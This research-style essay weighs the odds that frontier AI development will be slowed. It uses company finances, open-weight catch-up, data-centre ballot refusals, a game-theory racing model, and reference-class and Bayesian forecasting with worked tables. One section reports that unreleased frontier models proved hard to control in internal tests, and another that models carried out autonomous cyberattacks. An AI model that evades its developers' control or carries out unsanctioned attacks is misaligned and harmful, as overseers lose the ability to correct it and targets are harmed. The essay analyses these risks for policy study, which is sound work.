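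The companies have also made it expensive to stop. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The cost of entry discourages a company from starting, but once it has signed the contracts, it owes much of the money whether or not it trains another model. It therefore has a stronger incentive to continue than it had to start. Most of the geoengineering researchers who gave up their experiments had no similar obligations.

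### How quickly a comparison goes out of date

In 2023 Harrison valued Anthropic at about $5 billion and OpenAI at about $30 billion. Anthropic's first-day value was 350 times Harrison's figure for it.

Harrison used these numbers in an argument about lobbying. Climate protesters had won changes in British policy even though the largest oil companies were together worth about $1 trillion, and a single AI company had far less money to fight regulation with. Anthropic alone is now worth more than all those oil companies were by Harrison's figure. The specialist AI companies are therefore no longer small, but the industry as a whole has changed less than this comparison suggests, because the technology giants were already worth several trillion dollars in 2023, as Harrison noted.

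Harrison also described AI models as fairly narrow in use, mainly for improving products and analysing data. ChatGPT now has more than 100 million paying users, not counting those who use it for free, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

None of this makes Harrison's comparison wrong for 2023. But a comparison should give a date for each technology, because a technology that is easy to restrain early on may be hard to restrain later. Harrison made a similar point about geoengineering, where protesters stopped university experiments at an early stage. Harrison suggested that the best time for AI protests might have been the 2010s, when universities did much more of the leading research.

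The 2026 figures will also go out of date, and they could fall. OpenAI's revenue has been flat for two months and is about 20% below what the company expected. If investors lost patience and AI development slowed, that would be a stall but not restraint. Someone compiling cases later could easily confuse the two if protests were happening at the same time.

### How fast others catch up

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the numbers that define it, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. The time such models take to match the best closed ones roughly measures how fast capabilities spread beyond the companies that first built them.

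*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored as high on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These lags show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and the lag then grew because no better open-weight model followed it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lags may be longer.

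Lags also differ between skills. In October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The overall figure therefore makes some dangerous abilities look easier to copy than they are. But even seven months is short compared with the years a state needs to build a nuclear weapon.

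Fast copying makes restraint by one company less useful, since others will soon be able to do the same thing. If the leading companies made no progress for 93 days and Moonshot kept its present pace, Kimi's successors would be roughly level with today's best public models. But they might take longer if Moonshot learns partly from what the leaders release, since it would have less to learn from.

However, copying also reduces the share of the value that a builder can keep, which weakens the temptation to build. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scores close to it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, and describe the fear that cheap rivals will destroy the leaders' profit margins.

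Lower prices and discounts have had little effect on revenue so far. They cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Customers evidently pay a lot for a lead of a few months. This gives each company a strong reason to keep improving its models, because its lead disappears within months if it stops.

### Military value and substitutes

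Governments are often reluctant to restrain technologies that have military value, as frontier AI already does. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model can carry out every stage of a cyberattack on a real network without human help. It also concludes that the United States must speed up its work on AI for attack and defence, which is the kind of work Booz Allen sells as a defence contractor.

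Evidence also comes from researchers with less to gain commercially. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Criminals as well as armies can afford attacks at that price, so governments have reason both to want the ability and to keep it from others. Governments felt much the same about nuclear weapons, but most states went without them, often under pressure from a stronger state or under its protection.

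Harrison thought AI companies were less likely than DuPont to accept a phase-out because frontier models had no obvious substitute. That is true if a government wants to remove AI altogether. But people who propose slowing AI mostly want to delay the next models, and customers could keep using the present ones. Society would give up the next models' advantages over the present ones for as long as the delay lasted.

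Falling behind is costly for a single company. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after a poor reception for its GPT-6.2 models, while Anthropic and Google were winning customers. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2's share of spending by software developers was 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. A company that paused alone might lose customers just as quickly. If all of them paused together, customers would have nowhere better to go, and each company would keep much more of its revenue. The substitute problem is therefore much worse when one company holds back than when all of them do.

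### Chips and data centres

Korzekwa expected the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful AI needed large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. Frontier training currently needs both. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A few governments could therefore restrict most of this computing power.

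The chips are also scarce. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than computing power under long contracts. If the best-funded companies have to pay extra for chips, a newcomer will struggle to assemble enough of them in secret. But the amount of new computing power added each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a quantity that only a few companies can afford today may be common in a few years.

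It is easier to locate a data centre than to tell what it is being used for. A half-built nuclear power station is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would need to see inside, which is one argument for Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators in the companies.

Control over sites also matters less once a developer has published a model's weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The nuclear comparison is therefore strongest for training new frontier models and weak for models people have already downloaded.

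The nuclear cases also set too low a standard if AI is as dangerous as some people fear. A policy that halves the number of nuclear power stations built also roughly halves the waste they produce. But Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Restraint that worked in most countries would then still fail, even though researchers collecting cases would count it as a success.

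### Whether a dangerous AI is worth building

Grace argues that an AI that would probably destroy its maker, however clever, belongs with the machines nobody builds because they are useless. Someone might build it by mistake, but people have no economic incentive to build something that will kill them. The enormous valuations would then be irrelevant, since they measure the value of AI that works as intended.

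The argument is sound if everyone who could build such an AI expects it to be ruinous. Grace recognises that they may not, and uses a simple game to explore what happens when the danger is uncertain. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both of them 10. If there is no disaster and only one has built, that player takes 10 from the other. A player can expect the following:

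| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start. In the usual arms race, by contrast, each side gains by building regardless of what the other does.

Each player's best choice depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. A player who builds alone expects 9 − 20*p*, which is above zero only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player is already building, a player expects −1 − 10*p* from joining in and −10 from holding back. Joining is therefore better whenever *p* is below 90%. Below 45% both players build, and above 90% neither does. In between, each wants to do what the other does.

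Now suppose one player thinks the chance of disaster is 10% and the other thinks it is 70%. The optimist builds regardless of what the pessimist does. The pessimist would much prefer that nobody built, but once the optimist has started, the pessimist expects a payoff of −8 from building and −10 from holding back. So both build, even though one of them thinks disaster is more likely than not.

Grace admits that her numbers are made up and that extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the price of the research. If the loss from a disaster is 100 instead of 10, the first threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, so players become much less willing to go first. The second threshold stays at 90%, because in this game the first builder creates all the risk and a second adds none. A worse disaster therefore doesn't make players more willing to leave a race that has already started. If a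 second builder did add to the risk, because rivals in a hurry take less care, the second threshold would fall too.

Disagreement matters more as the number of capable developers grows. If each of five developers has an 80% chance of concluding that a system is too dangerous to build, and they judge independently, the chance that all five hold back is 33%. With ten developers, it is 11%. Real developers see much of the same evidence, so they would agree more often than this, but they might also all make the same mistake.

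Anthropic is a useful test because it says it takes the risk seriously. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An independent trust can choose most of its directors. Yet it builds frontier models and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to building more. Its leaders presumably think they can manage the risk, or that others would build the models anyway, and either belief is enough to defeat Grace's argument in practice.

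Developers could also reach a dangerous model gradually. Each new model has so far been worth selling, and nobody knows in advance which will be the first its maker can't control. A company may therefore reasonably but wrongly expect its next model to be valuable.

Grace also argues that racing may be a mistake even for a player who expects to survive. In another of her models, an AI that lacks the right goals has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the other player is racing as fast as possible. The best choice is still to put everything into safety, because half of that work also protects the other player's AI. This result depends on the other player using the safety research, but it suggests that companies could be racing because they have misjudged their own interests, and that better information might change their behavior. The 2026 letter from AI company employees shows that many insiders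 already want a way to slow down.

### Developing, releasing and using a model

A company can hold back an AI model by deciding not to train it, by training it but not releasing it, or by releasing it with limits on what people can do with it. Case collections often treat all three as restraint, although they affect danger very differently.

Models that companies have trained but not released are the most important current example. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI each have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer think the companies can release them safely. Some want to stop training, while others think the problems can be fixed. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models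 for internal use only.

Under the rule of recording each stage separately, this is a delay in release with no stall in development. Internal use may speed up development, because the companies use their models to write code and do research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Listing these models as technologies that companies refused to build would be wrong.

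Limits on building reactors also slowed the development of nuclear power. But Korzekwa is unsure whether limits on using AI would slow its development as much, because developers might build a dangerous system without deploying it widely, and the line between testing a model and deploying it is unclear.

Withholding models could still slow development by reducing the money available for it. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source Forlini cites. That would cover just under three years of losses at this year's rate. The money would run out sooner without new products to sell, though the company could keep selling the old ones. So withholding models might eventually limit training, but probably too late to affect the models that worry employees now.

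A company can also release a model after reducing what it can do. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attacks on software, then deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. This is an example of restraint by a company outside the United States. But Moonshot reduced one ability and still released the model, and people with the weights may be able to restore some of that ability through further training.

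Withheld models also distort the measure of copying. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing their best models, open-weight models would soon match the best public ones. The measured lag between them would shrink towards zero, even if the companies' actual lead were growing.

### Would local opposition stop AI or move it?

Maas also thought that public aversion had helped restrain past technologies and was weaker for AI, but it has since grown. CNBC counted 41 local measures about data centres on ballots in ten American states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

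These votes show that large AI facilities are visible, since residents knew about them and could object. They are much weaker evidence that people would give up AI. Opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Someone who votes against a data centre for those reasons can keep using ChatGPT, just as Italians kept using French nuclear electricity.

A company that loses a vote will probably look for another town. Customers rarely care where a data centre is, and most American towns held no such vote. It is too early to know how many projects have moved, but we can estimate how much the votes could matter by asking how long a cut in new computing power would set the world back. Because new capacity doubles every nine months, halving it costs nine months. For other cuts, if growth continues at the same rate:

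**delay = 9 months × log₂(1 ÷ share of new capacity that remains)**

The table assumes that the United States would otherwise receive 72% of the world's new capacity, as it has since 2022. The sizes of the refusals are invented.

| What happens | Fall in the world's new capacity | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Towns refuse 5% of new American capacity, and 90% of that moves | 0.4% | About a day |
| Towns refuse 5%, and none of it moves | 3.6% | 2 weeks |
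| The whole country refuses, and half moves abroad | 36% | 6 months |
| The whole country refuses, and none of it moves | 72% | 17 months |

Scattered refusals therefore make little difference, even if the projects never find another site. A national refusal would make a large difference, but only if other countries did not take the work. Refusals delay the growth of computing power, and they would delay AI itself by less if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the chips they had.

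The estimate could be too low if the refusals spread, or if the remaining sites are worse. A company that has to move may wait years for a new electricity connection, and rising costs could make investors more cautious about the whole industry. A researcher could test this by following the rejected projects for a few years and recording which ones the companies built elsewhere, how much later, and how much smaller.

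## Turning the cases into a probability

A forecaster estimating a probability, such as the chance that governments slow frontier AI within ten years, has to decide which past cases to count and how much weight to give each. The choice of cases often determines the estimate. Mustafa Suleyman, Charlie Harrison and the economist Robin Hanson each put AI in a different reference class, and their conclusions depend heavily on the class they chose.

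### Three reference classes

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar treat AI as a general-purpose technology, which spreads through the whole economy and leads to many other inventions, as electricity did. They argue that nearly every foundational technology has become cheaper, easier to use and eventually widespread, a pattern they call a "seemingly immutable law". According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, all of which spread around the world.

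The book gives two more reasons to doubt that a moratorium on AI would happen or help. Countries and companies are unlikely to give up something so valuable on their own, and societies that stop developing technology tend to become unstable. Suleyman still wants containment, meaning the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. He doubts that this is possible but thinks it has to be, and the book ends with ten steps towards it.

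The 24 technologies are weak evidence because, like the "major breakthroughs" discussed earlier, they earned the name by spreading.

Harrison rejects this class and compares AI with technologies that had similar commercial and strategic drivers and drew similar objections. The Luddites are a poor match by this test because they feared for their jobs, whereas protest groups such as PauseAI mainly fear a catastrophe.

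This is a better way to choose cases because it is based on the likely causes of restraint. But we still can't tell from it whether restraint is easier or harder for AI. A government can supervise a few large companies more easily than thousands of tinkerers, but large companies can afford to lobby and sue.

Hanson argued in 2026 that AI belongs with the other big changes of the past few centuries. Most of them were also unprecedented in some way, so being unprecedented does not set AI apart. Opponents often blocked such changes in a large region for a time, and Hanson thinks this usually went badly for the region. He therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually harmful before supporting a block. He considers several proposed differences, such as AI's greater intelligence and the speed of the change, and thinks none of them makes AI an exception.

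Hanson also doubts that a pause would end at the right time. He says that past bans usually lasted until outside forces ended them, and that no committee has ever had the power to hold back a change until it judged the change good. He adds that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause.

Suleyman mainly asks whether people can hold AI back, while Hanson mainly asks whether they should. Hanson's premise that opponents have often blocked big changes regionally is even some evidence that restraint is feasible.

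One reader objected that regional cases cannot show how much harm a worldwide pause would do. A region that blocks a technology falls behind its neighbours, which would not happen if every country paused. But other harms would be greater. Europe could import GM feed and Italy could import nuclear electricity, while a worldwide pause would leave no country to import from or to show what the others were missing. The regional record could therefore exaggerate or understate the harm of a worldwide pause.

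Another reader argued that opponents usually win when they are right, so the changes that went ahead were mostly good. This exposes a selection problem in Hanson's record. We can see that a region lost out by blocking a change only if another region adopted it. Changes that every region refused are therefore missing from the record, and they may include the most harmful ones.

### The reference class problem

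The *reference class problem* is that we can classify the same event in many ways, and its probability can change with the classification. For example, we would estimate very different probabilities from earlier cases depending on how we classify frontier AI.

| How we classify frontier AI | Record | Rate of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose technology | None of 24 stopped | 0% |
| A strategic project that a state has launched | 7 of 17 nuclear weapons programmes ended without a weapon | 41% |
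| A military technology that governments have tried to limit | 24 of 41 attempts succeeded | 59% |
| A strategic project that a state has considered | 21 of 31 states never acquired a nuclear weapon | 68% |

Each description fits AI to some extent. The forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* points out that people can almost always pick a class that gives the result they want. The writer offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem.

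Treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency may not avoid the reference class problem. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recommend Bayesian methods for events that have no reference class, such as a war with North Korea, because these methods let people state a belief and revise it as evidence arrives. But the philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that degree-of-belief accounts have a reference class problem of their own. A forecaster who starts from a 20% belief still has to explain why it is 20%, and the explanation will usually mention some group of similar cases.

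Statistics is more helpful when there are many predictions to make. A hospital that forecasts recovery for thousands of patients can check which way of grouping them predicts best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem in this situation but cannot solve it for an individual case, which is what a worldwide slowdown of AI would be.

A forecaster can at least choose reference classes whose members share likely causes of restraint, choose them before looking up the outcomes, and report the results for several classes. If the results range from 0% to 68%, that range is an important finding.

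### How much a list should change our minds

Bayes' rule tells us how far to revise a belief when new evidence arrives:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)**

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is close to 1, the evidence barely matters, however impressive it looks.

Suppose 2,000 technologies have met serious objections, and we want to know whether restraint is common (20% of them, or 400 cases) or rare (2%, or 40 cases). A diligent searcher looks for cases of restraint and stops after finding 20. The searcher would probably succeed either way, say with a 99% chance if restraint is common and 95% if it is rare. The likelihood ratio is 99/95, or about 1.04, so someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise their probability that restraint is common from 50% to about 51%.

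The same list would be more informative if only 300 technologies had met serious objections. Two per cent of 300 is six, so nobody could find 20 genuine cases if restraint were that rare. The rate would have to be at least 20/300, or about 7%. A list therefore sets a minimum for the base rate, but we can calculate that minimum only if we know roughly how many technologies met serious objections.

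The amount of searching needed to find the cases is also evidence of how common restraint is. A searcher who examined technologies in random order would find the twentieth case after about 100 technologies if restraint were common and about 1,000 if it were rare. Compilers could record how many candidates they examined, which might be more informative than the cases themselves.

Suleyman's 24 technologies are even less informative about the stall rate. A technology has to spread to get on the list, so all 24 will have spread whatever the stall rate is, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

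A list is much stronger evidence against the claim that restraint never happens. One sound case refutes that claim, even if we don't know which case it is. If each of ten cases has only a 30% chance of being sound, and the chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one is. This objection does not refute Suleyman's claim, because his claim covers *almost* every foundational technology and allows for a long delay before a technology spreads.

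### A worked update

Now suppose a forecaster has a collection that includes both stalls and technologies that went ahead. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The forecaster starts with a 20% estimate of the chance that a technology like frontier AI stalls. To update it, we also need to know how firmly the forecaster holds it. The *beta distribution*, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a rate, expresses this as a number of imaginary earlier cases. Beta(1,4) means that the forecaster is about as confident as if they had already seen five cases, of which one stalled and four went ahead. New cases are simply added to these:

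**estimate = (1 + stalls) ÷ (5 + stalls + technologies that went ahead)**

The collection has 12 cases, nine of which stalled. If every case counts equally, the estimate rises from 20% to 10/17, or 59%.

But some cases may be poorly documented, and some may have little in common with AI, so the forecaster weights each case by its factual soundness multiplied by its similarity to AI, each scored from 0 to 1.

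| Cases | Number | Soundness | Similarity | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented stalls, fairly similar to AI | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Stalls with disputed causes | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Doubtful stalls, unlike AI | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Technologies that went ahead | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The nine stalls now count as 1.5 cases and the other three as 1.2. The estimate is 2.5/7.7, or 32%. Most of the difference from 59% is due to the seven weaker stalls, which together count for less than two good ones.

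The 32% estimate is very uncertain. The calculation gives a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 9% and 61%. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate, which counts as five imaginary cases, while the weighted real cases add up to only 2.7. A forecaster who started at 5% with the same confidence would end at 23%, and one who started at 50% would end at 52%.

The scale of the weights is another judgement. Doubling every weight raises the estimate to 38%, and halving every weight lowers it to 28%. Nobody has a good way to tell whether nuclear power's similarity to AI is 0.3 or 0.6, so it would be wise to show the result for both.

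### Adding selection bias

So far we have assumed that the collector was equally likely to include technologies that stalled and ones that went ahead. To drop this assumption, we divide the odds in the collection (1.5 to 1.2) by the inclusion ratio, keep the total weight at 2.7, and update again.

| Inclusion ratio | Weight of stalls | Weight of the rest | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 45% |
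| 1/2 | 1.93 | 0.77 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 32% |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.66 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 2.16 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 17% |

The same 12 cases support estimates from 17% to 45%. At an inclusion ratio of 5, they leave the 20% starting estimate unchanged. Above 5, they lower it, even though three-quarters of the cases are stalls, because most of the stalls have low weights. Stalls make up only 56% of the total weight, whereas we would expect about 71% with an inclusion ratio of 10 and a 20% base rate.

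Similarity weights do not remove this bias, because they apply only to cases in the collection. Suppose the collector overlooked three technologies that resembled AI, met strong objections and went ahead anyway. If each had a weight of 0.4, including them would lower the estimate from 32% to 28%. Including ten such cases would lower it to 21%.

Weights can also add bias. Someone who hopes restraint works may unknowingly rate the successful cases as more similar to AI. One safeguard is to ask other people to rate similarity from descriptions that leave out how each case ended.

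### Counting the same decision several times

The formula treats each case as a separate piece of evidence, but cases often share a cause. Germany, Italy, Belgium and Japan all turned against nuclear power at some point. The Fukushima accident influenced several of these decisions, and the countries were rejecting much the same technology. Counting them as four separate cases therefore overstates the evidence.

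A formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction:

**effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)**

Here *n* is the number of related cases, and the correlation runs from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always turn out the same way. If five of the nine stalls were five countries' decisions on nuclear power, with a correlation of 0.8, they would count as about 1.2 cases (5/4.2). The unweighted estimate would then fall from 59% to 47%.

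Technologies that spread can be related too. Railways depended on steam engines and the internet depended on computers, so these four technologies are fewer than four independent examples of technology spreading.

### Evidence on forecasting by analogy

Even careful calculations are of little use if past cases are a poor guide to new ones. People often use analogies badly. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine, officials relied on a single comparison, the British port of Milford Haven, which had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

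In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a more disciplined method. Each expert lists as many similar situations as possible, rates their similarity from 0 to 10, and says which outcome each one implies. An administrator then uses the outcome implied by the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

They tried this on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts so experts would not recognise them, and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, and those using structured analogies 46%. Accuracy rose to 60% when the expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though this figure comes from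 only 23 forecasts.

Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, reports 22 forecasts in which experts predicted something other than what their own analogies implied. The experts were right 25% of the time, while following the analogies would have been right 45% of the time. Greater experience in managing conflicts did not improve the forecasts. Confidence was also a poor guide in a related study of unaided experts, whose high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and low-confidence ones 41%, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

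One result from Green and Armstrong counts against the weighted update above. When they combined all the analogies, with or without similarity weights, the forecasts were right only 39% to 40% of the time. Using only the closest analogy worked better. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only eight conflicts, and a single analogy gives a yes or no instead of a probability. AI also has no very close match among the technologies compared earlier. But if one case is clearly more similar than the rest, a forecaster should be wary of letting a dozen weak analogies outweigh it.

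Later tests have been small. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes, a laptop subsidy for students and internet-safety training for parents. Analogies improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgement, much less than Green and Armstrong found, perhaps because the experts recalled only about one analogy each and made the final forecast themselves. The Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous forecasts after seeing a summary of the group's answers, improved accuracy by 27%. A group that discussed its analogies over dinner improved most, by 54.4%, but this was a single group of five people.

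Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, used a disguised European space mission and also found that analogies helped, especially when people pooled them in groups. They cite Armstrong and Green, who developed the method, for an average error reduction of 40% across ten earlier comparisons.

The method can still fail if the analogies are badly chosen. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the "global warming alarm movement", asking experts with different views to suggest similar alarms and then screening the suggestions. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". Calling the subject an alarm may have encouraged people to think of false alarms.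 Similarly, asking for past examples of "technology panics" will produce a different list from asking for "safety rules".

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether language models forecast better when told to use these methods. The study gave four models from 2024 a set of 100 questions with 38 prompts. It measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

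Asking the models for analogies lowered the error by 0.002, and asking for a base rate first lowered it by 0.011, but both differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Asking for Bayesian reasoning clearly made the forecasts worse, raising the error by 0.030. It also produced forecasts further from 50% than any other prompt, so the models may have become overconfident. This suggests that working through the steps of Bayes' rule can give a forecaster more confidence than the inputs justify, even though the rule itself is correct. Current models are much stronger and may respond differently.

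None of these tests involved a question as distant and unusual as whether governments will slow AI. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) looked for topics on which long-range forecasters had a "sporting chance" and chose changes to national borders and to countries' nuclear status, because such changes are rare and have known causes. AI policy, by contrast, has changed considerably in the past six months.

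### From a probability to a delay

The 32% estimate is the chance that a stall begins at some point during the period over which the forecaster followed each past technology. If that period was 30 years and the chance of a stall beginning is the same each year, the chance is 12% over ten years and 6% over five. A forecaster who applied the full 32% to the next five years would overstate the chance about fivefold.

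It also says nothing about how much a stall would matter. For that we need its reach and its length:

**expected delay = chance of a slowdown × share of the world's work affected × duration**

The share should exclude work that moves elsewhere. If a country has 72% of the world's AI computing power and half its work moves to other countries, the share is 36%. Like the earlier estimates of regional stops, the formula assumes that progress is proportional to the amount of work.

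In the next example, the 32% covers three kinds of slowdown, over whatever period the forecaster cares about. The chances and durations are invented.

| Outcome | Chance | Share of world work affected | Duration | Delay if it happens | Contribution to expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 68% | 0% | None | None | None |
| Short American slowdown | 20% | 36% | 2 years | 9 months | 1.7 months |
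| Long American slowdown | 9% | 36% | 5 years | 22 months | 1.9 months |
| International slowdown | 3% | 80% | 10 years | 8 years | 2.9 months |

The expected delay is about six and a half months. Reporting only this average would hide that none of the four outcomes is close to it, that the most likely outcome is no delay, and that the least likely outcome accounts for 44% of the average.

The example also shows that the chance of an international slowdown deserves more careful estimation than the chance of a short American one. Raising the chance of an international slowdown from 3% to 6% would add almost three months to the expected delay, while the same three-point increase for a short American slowdown would add about eight days. National bans make up much of the case collections, but the most useful precedents for this forecast are the few cases in which most of the capable countries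 held back together.
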